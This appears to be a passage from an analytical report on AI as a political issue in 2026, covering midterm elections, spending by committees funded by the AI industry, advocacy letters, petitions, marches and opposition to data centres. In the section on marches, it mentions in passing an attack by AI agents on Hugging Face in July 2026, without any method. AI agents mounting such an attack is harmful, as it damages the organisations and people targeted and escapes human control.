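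The memo is good evidence that Republican professionals, who had private polling, thought the issue was hurting Husted. But a campaign committee may write a memo to get a candidate or an industry to change course, so it isn't a neutral estimate of the issue's effect on votes.

CBS News (2026) reports that Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown. He also led by large margins among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. Brown had represented Ohio in the Senate before, so voters knew him well, and he was running in an excellent year for Democrats. We can't tell from the exit poll what would have happened if he had spent his advertising money on grocery prices.

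In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on data centres and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but before the election he said the state would stop issuing new permits, possibly to remove the difference between the candidates on the issue. Hinojosa answered that his pause existed "in name only", and an advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some permits.

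Texans had many other reasons to vote Democratic. Head Topics' *AP Voter Poll Links Trump Policies and Inflation to Republican Midterm Losses* (2026) reports that about two in ten Texas voters said inflation had caused their families severe hardship, and about three-quarters of them voted for James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. He also won a majority of the six in ten who reported moderate hardship. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas. Voters who wanted to punish Republicans over prices would have voted for Hinojosa whatever she said about data centres.

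A rough check would be to compare Hinojosa with Democrats on the same ballot who campaigned on other issues. If she got 53% and they averaged 52% (invented figures), her stance on data centres, her personality and Abbott's unpopularity together would account for about one point. The comparison would miss any votes her stance won for the whole party, but it would remove most of the national swing.

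PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, so the same check would be useful there.

### Races with AI money

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on candidates to influence AI regulation. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter regulation and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still undecided.

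Those success rates, 59% and at least 85%, don't show that voters preferred light regulation, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis showing that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

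The networks' candidates also didn't always represent their funders' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Its first advertisement for a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, called him a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly, as Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. If such an advertisement wins votes, it shows that money or Trump's name can win votes, but not whether the issue of AI can.

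The clearest contest between the two networks was a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

A primary is in some ways a good test, because voters can choose a candidate based on AI without leaving their party. The pro-regulation side also spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Bores's defeat is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong record on AI safety wins elections by itself. But Democrats who wanted AI rules may have assumed that any Democrat would support such rules, and other things about Bores and his rivals surely mattered. We also can't tell from one defeat how much was due to his position and how much to the $8 million in attacks.

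Building the Future, a group linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina in the last weeks of her campaign, according to Miller and colleagues. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said her defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you".

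But the group got involved because Graham was already in trouble, so her weakness partly caused the spending. Andrews' technology programme included phone-free schools and protections for children online, which can appeal to parents who have no opinion on AI. Republicans also lost in places where AI companies spent little.

Politicians may still react to these results as if AI had decided them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared the industry's money. If he is right, the election could affect AI policy even if the issue swayed few voters.

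### A hypothetical estimate of votes moved

No one has measured how many votes AI moved in 2026, but a simple calculation shows what would have to be true for the number to be large. It follows the model of a vote as a weighted sum, and multiplies three shares:

votes AI could decide = share giving AI weight × share of those who see a difference × share of those whose other issues nearly balance

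A low figure for the first share is 4%, the proportion who made AI their first or second issue in Echelon Insights' June poll. A high figure is 23%, from the exit polls. For the last share, Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) found that 9% of likely voters were undecided about Congress in August, and Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battleground Update* (2026) found that 18% were "persuadable" in 67 closely fought districts in May. The middle share and the whole middle row are guesses.

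| Hypothetical case | Give AI weight | See a difference | Other issues nearly balance | Votes AI could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 25% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 13% | 0.65% |
| High | 23% | 75% | 18% | 3.1% |

In the middle case, AI could decide 6,500 of every million votes. If all of these voters prefer the candidate with stricter AI rules, AI switches about 3,250 votes, because their other issues balance and about half would have voted for that candidate anyway. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the winning margin changes by 6,500 votes, or 0.65 percentage points. The change is smaller if some of these voters prefer lighter rules.

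That is enough to decide a very close race but far too little to produce a landslide. Even in the high estimate, which assumes every exit-poll answer is accurate, the margin shifts by only about 3 points.

The result of this calculation could be too high, because people who care about AI are more often Democrats, and committed Democrats are seldom undecided. It could also be too low, because someone who gives AI a great deal of weight may switch even when their other issues clearly favour one candidate. The calculation also leaves out turnout, so it would miss any votes from people who would have stayed at home if they hadn't been angry about a data centre.

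A message's effect depends on how much it changes these shares. If a campaign raised the share of voters who give AI weight from 10% to 12%, without changing the other two middle figures, the margin would move by 0.13 points. If it instead convinced voters that the candidates disagreed about AI, raising the second share from 50% to 75%, the margin would move by about 0.33 points. A campaign could gain more from telling people who already care about AI where the candidates stand than from persuading a few more people to care.

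## Letters, donations, protests and local campaigns

Tens of thousands of people have written to legislators about the dangers of AI, and marches have drawn a few hundred people at a time. Opponents of data centres have organised in far more places and have often won. Most of these opponents seem to be worried about something other than AI, though some campaigners conclude from their example that people will act on AI once the danger is close to home.

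### Letters sent through campaign tools

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at almost everything. It offers online tools for writing to politicians. Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used them to send over 160,000 messages about the risk of extinction, according to *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026).

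That is about five messages per person. An American who writes twice to their representative and both senators sends six, so the number of people is a better measure of participation than the number of messages. Few people took part compared with the number who contact Congress. Even the lowest estimate, 8% of American adults in a year, is about 21 million people, or roughly 700 for every person who used ControlAI's tools in either country.

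ControlAI's audience figures allow a rough calculation of its conversion rate, the share of people it reached who then acted. Andrea reports that the group made videos with content creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. In an assessment on an online forum, lgonza (2026) and a co-author report that ControlAI's mailing list had over 200,000 people by May 2026, about a quarter of them British, and that the British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails.

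| Audience | Recorded action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million subscribers to the creators' channels | 30,000 people wrote to lawmakers | 0.15% |
| 200,000 people on the mailing list | 30,000 people wrote to lawmakers | 15% |
| 50,000 British people on the mailing list | 10,000 emails | 0.2 emails per person |

The first two rates are based on the same 30,000 people, but they differ by a factor of 100 because they are shares of different audiences. Most subscribers to a channel never watch a particular video, so 0.15% is probably too low for people who saw one. The 15% is probably too high, because some people may have joined the list when they used the tool to write. The list had four more months to grow than the count of writers.

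The British participation rate was 20% of subscribers if everyone who wrote sent one email, but only about 4% if they sent five each, like ControlAI's users overall. Emails from advocacy groups had an average "action rate" of 6.9% in 2024, according to FiscalNote (2025), which sells the software that many of these groups use. That figure appears to be for a single email, while ControlAI's subscribers had months to act. These rates therefore give no clear sign that people who worry about AI are unusually willing, or unusually reluctant, to write once they have joined a list.

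These rates do not measure the effect of a message about AI on the people who see it. People chose to watch the videos and join the list, many had probably worried about AI for years, and some would have written to a politician anyway. The counts also come from an organisation that uses them to attract donors, and no outsider seems to have audited them.

### Petitions, marches and donations

The UK Parliament's petition website counts only signatures that people confirm by email, which makes its figures more reliable than most. In autumn 2026, these figures showed far more interest in data centres than in military AI. Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* asked the government to examine the effects on wildlife, water, energy and land. Lidstone's *Ban the construction of new AI data centres* cited similar concerns, as well as noise. Bailey's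 *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* called for Britain to support a treaty.

| Petition | Period | Signatures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on data centres | 26 October–22 November | 28,882 | about 1,070 |
| Ban on new data centres | 11 August–2 September | 4,115 | about 190 |
| Rules on military AI | 16 October–4 November | 212 | about 11 |

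The two data-centre petitions make similar complaints, yet one gathered signatures almost six times as fast as the other. The difference may be due to promotion more than to what people think of data centres, since a petition that a large organisation sends to its members can do much better than an equally appealing one that nobody promotes. A lack of promotion could also explain the low count for military AI.

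Warnings about superintelligence have also attracted many signatures. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, collected more than 30,000 for its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 100,000 for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute counted the signatures itself. People anywhere in the world could sign, so a legislator could not tell how many signers were constituents.

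Marches have been much smaller. On 28 February 2026, "more than 300 people" walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to a press release by PauseAI (2026), which helped organise the march and wants a pause in the development of advanced AI. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, later put the number at "around 300". But Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that organisers said up to 500 came, and a volunteer who marched wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). Nobody independent seems to have published a head count, but about 300 is the most believable figure because organisers have little reason to understate the size of their own march.

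The marchers had different aims, so we can't assume that all 300 were protesting against the risk of human extinction. PauseAI organised the event with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harm AI does now, and the speakers included people affected by AI systems. Many of the marchers did not follow the industry closely. Those Transformer interviewed had not been following that week's big AI story, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. This makes the march better evidence of wider public interest than a gathering of AI researchers would be.

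In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (June 2025), Social Change Lab, the research group behind the British trial of 11 arguments, listed five ingredients it thought an AI safety movement lacked: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story, money, and politicians open to change. AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like a possible trigger event. When PauseAI UK marched in London again after the attack, it drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that a march on the two companies on 17 September drew "dozens". These counts are too vague to rule out modest growth, but the attack did not produce a mass movement within a few months. The lab would explain this by saying that trigger events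 amplify existing movements, and this one was still small.

No one seems to publish a count of small donations to groups that campaign on AI. The large sums in the 2026 midterms came mostly from companies and rich individuals, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary people will pay for. American political committees must report the total they receive from people who give $200 or less, so researchers could measure small gifts to committees that work only on AI. They couldn't do the same for non-profits, which don't have to report that total.

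### Opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres have been larger and more successful. By March 2025, Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, had counted 142 opposition groups in 24 American states. It estimated that local opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. A year later there were reportedly more than 800 groups in 49 states. Opposition had reportedly stalled projects worth over $156 billion in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

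The dollar figures probably overstate the movement's strength. They are developers' announced budgets for projects that may never have gone ahead. A delayed data centre may open a year later, and a blocked one may be built in the next county. Developers also abandon sites because they can't get enough electricity, and local opponents may get credit for that.

The local ballot measures of November 2026, nearly all of which went against data centres, are firmer evidence. More than half of them began with citizens rather than officials, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Those citizens had to draft the measures and persuade neighbours to sign for them, which takes far more effort than answering a poll.

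The measures themselves give one reason to doubt that they are worry about AI turned into action. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many cap a data centre's demand for power, typically at 25 megawatts, and some only impose a delay, such as 180 days. A cap makes sense to someone who worries about the electricity grid, but it would hardly satisfy someone who fears losing control of AI, because companies could train the same system in another state.

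The reasons people give are also mostly local. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind an Ohio poll, points to electricity bills and local control in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Few people in the August survey mentioned a broad distrust of AI, but even a small share of a large movement could outnumber everyone who has ever marched about superintelligence.

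Even someone whose only worry was AI would find a data centre easier to fight than superintelligence, because one person's effort counts for more in a local decision. The project also has an address, an owner and a hearing date, and the town council can refuse it, while there is no hearing at which officials approve or reject superintelligence.

Campaigns against data centres don't by themselves show that people fear AI. People fight other local projects in the same way, and residents have blocked wind farms and new housing, including in places where most people say they favour both.

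The type of action also matters when comparing movements, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. Campaigners sometimes compare a petition in one town with the London march to show how much stronger the data-centre movement is, but the difference disappears when marches are compared with marches. Platformer reports that 200 people marched on Virginia's capital against data centres in early 2026, fewer than marched in London that February. The opposition to data centres is strong because it has hundreds of local groups, each with a decision to influence, rather than big national crowds.

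### What legislators notice

Legislators have to infer how worried their constituents are from polls, letters, calls, visits and election results, and guess what the people who stay silent think. A personal letter is evidence that a voter cared enough to write, and perhaps that she will remember the answer at the next election. A form email sent through a campaign tool is weaker evidence because it takes so little effort to send. Congressional staff have told the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies how Congress works, that personal letters and visits influence undecided members more than form emails do.

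Contact from constituents can change how legislators vote. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole describe a field experiment in Michigan on a school anti-bullying bill. They randomly chose which state legislators would receive phone calls from constituents who supported the bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the 12-point estimate is rough. Bullying was also an easy issue, since few people will defend it and no rich industry was lobbying to protect it. A member of Congress who hears from 50 constituents about AI may also hear from several companies that want the opposite.

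ControlAI could run a similar test. Its British list has about 77 subscribers for each of the 650 constituencies. It could ask subscribers in a randomly chosen half of the constituencies to write to their MPs in March and ask the rest in May, then compare how many MPs in each half had backed its campaign by the end of April. At present it has only an estimate, reported by lgonza, that the 10,000 British emails directly led 5 to 10 politicians to sign its statement, or one signatory for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

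### Support from politicians without public pressure

Most of ControlAI's support in Parliament came from meetings with politicians. It began in December 2024 with no political contacts, and about three staff wrote to politicians, briefed them and asked them to sign. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians it briefed who were not already supporters then signed. lgonza calculates that ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, a similar climate campaign.

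The assessment discloses a conflict of interest. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI supplied some of the data and could comment on a draft. The 48.5% applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more sympathetic or curious than those who never replied. Sending the same briefing to every member of Parliament would almost certainly persuade a smaller share.

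Still, the campaign shows that a small group can win over politicians on an issue that few voters consider a priority. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually benefits from such conditions. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared fights over company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed these fights, and organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they could afford to lobby and because politicians and journalists relied on their expertise. Executive pay attracted much more public attention, which gave politicians more reason to defy business.

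Culpepper calls politics that gets little public attention "quiet politics". His evidence comes from case studies, so it can't show how much public attention matters by itself. The public may also notice an issue because business has already mishandled it. But the theory fits the data-centre votes fairly well. Mother Jones reports a claim by the advocacy group Data Center Resistance that companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 but lost nearly everywhere. If this is even roughly right, the extra spending had very little effect once voters were paying attention.

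The politics of advanced AI in Britain was still quiet when ControlAI began, and the industry had far better access to ministers. Ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. ControlAI mostly met backbench MPs and members of the House of Lords. The companies seem to have courted these politicians less, although MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. Quiet politics can therefore help an outside group collect signatures while insiders keep their influence over what the government does.

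The main objection to counting this as political success is that signing may carry very little political risk. lgonza considers the statement demanding because it mentions extinction and calls for regulation. But the sentence on extinction only reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called it a priority. The signatories then ask the government to deliver "on its promise" of binding rules, which a Labour MP could support without opposing party policy.

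Many of the signatories also risked little by signing. Thirty-two sat in the devolved legislatures, which don't vote on UK bills. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Lords, whose members never face an election, and the Commons. The signatories therefore included about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. If voters don't follow the issue, they won't punish an MP who signs and later does nothing. Support can also disappear when politicians lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

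Some supporters have gone further than the statement. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A politician who calls for a ban on a named technology has taken a clearer position than one who signs a general statement, and would be more embarrassed to back down.

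Yet these steps were also fairly safe. The ban was a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further without the government's support. The government opposed the bill and rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. On 19 November MPs held the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*), which put their views on record but could not change the law.

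Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI and announced a cabinet committee on the subject. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, so it may have had some influence. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cites more immediate reasons, including warnings from the government's AI Security Institute, Burnham's conversations with the heads of AI companies and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. This sequence of events cannot show what he would have done without ControlAI's campaign.

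The Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth began in 2005, had more public support than ControlAI's campaign. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The motion was as easy to sign as ControlAI's statement, but an MP who signed it and then opposed the bill would have had to explain that to constituents who had written. Few British MPs have received as many letters about AI. A Commons vote on binding rules that party leaders opposed would be a better test of ControlAI's support, because MPs who signed its statement would have to choose between standing by it and following their party.
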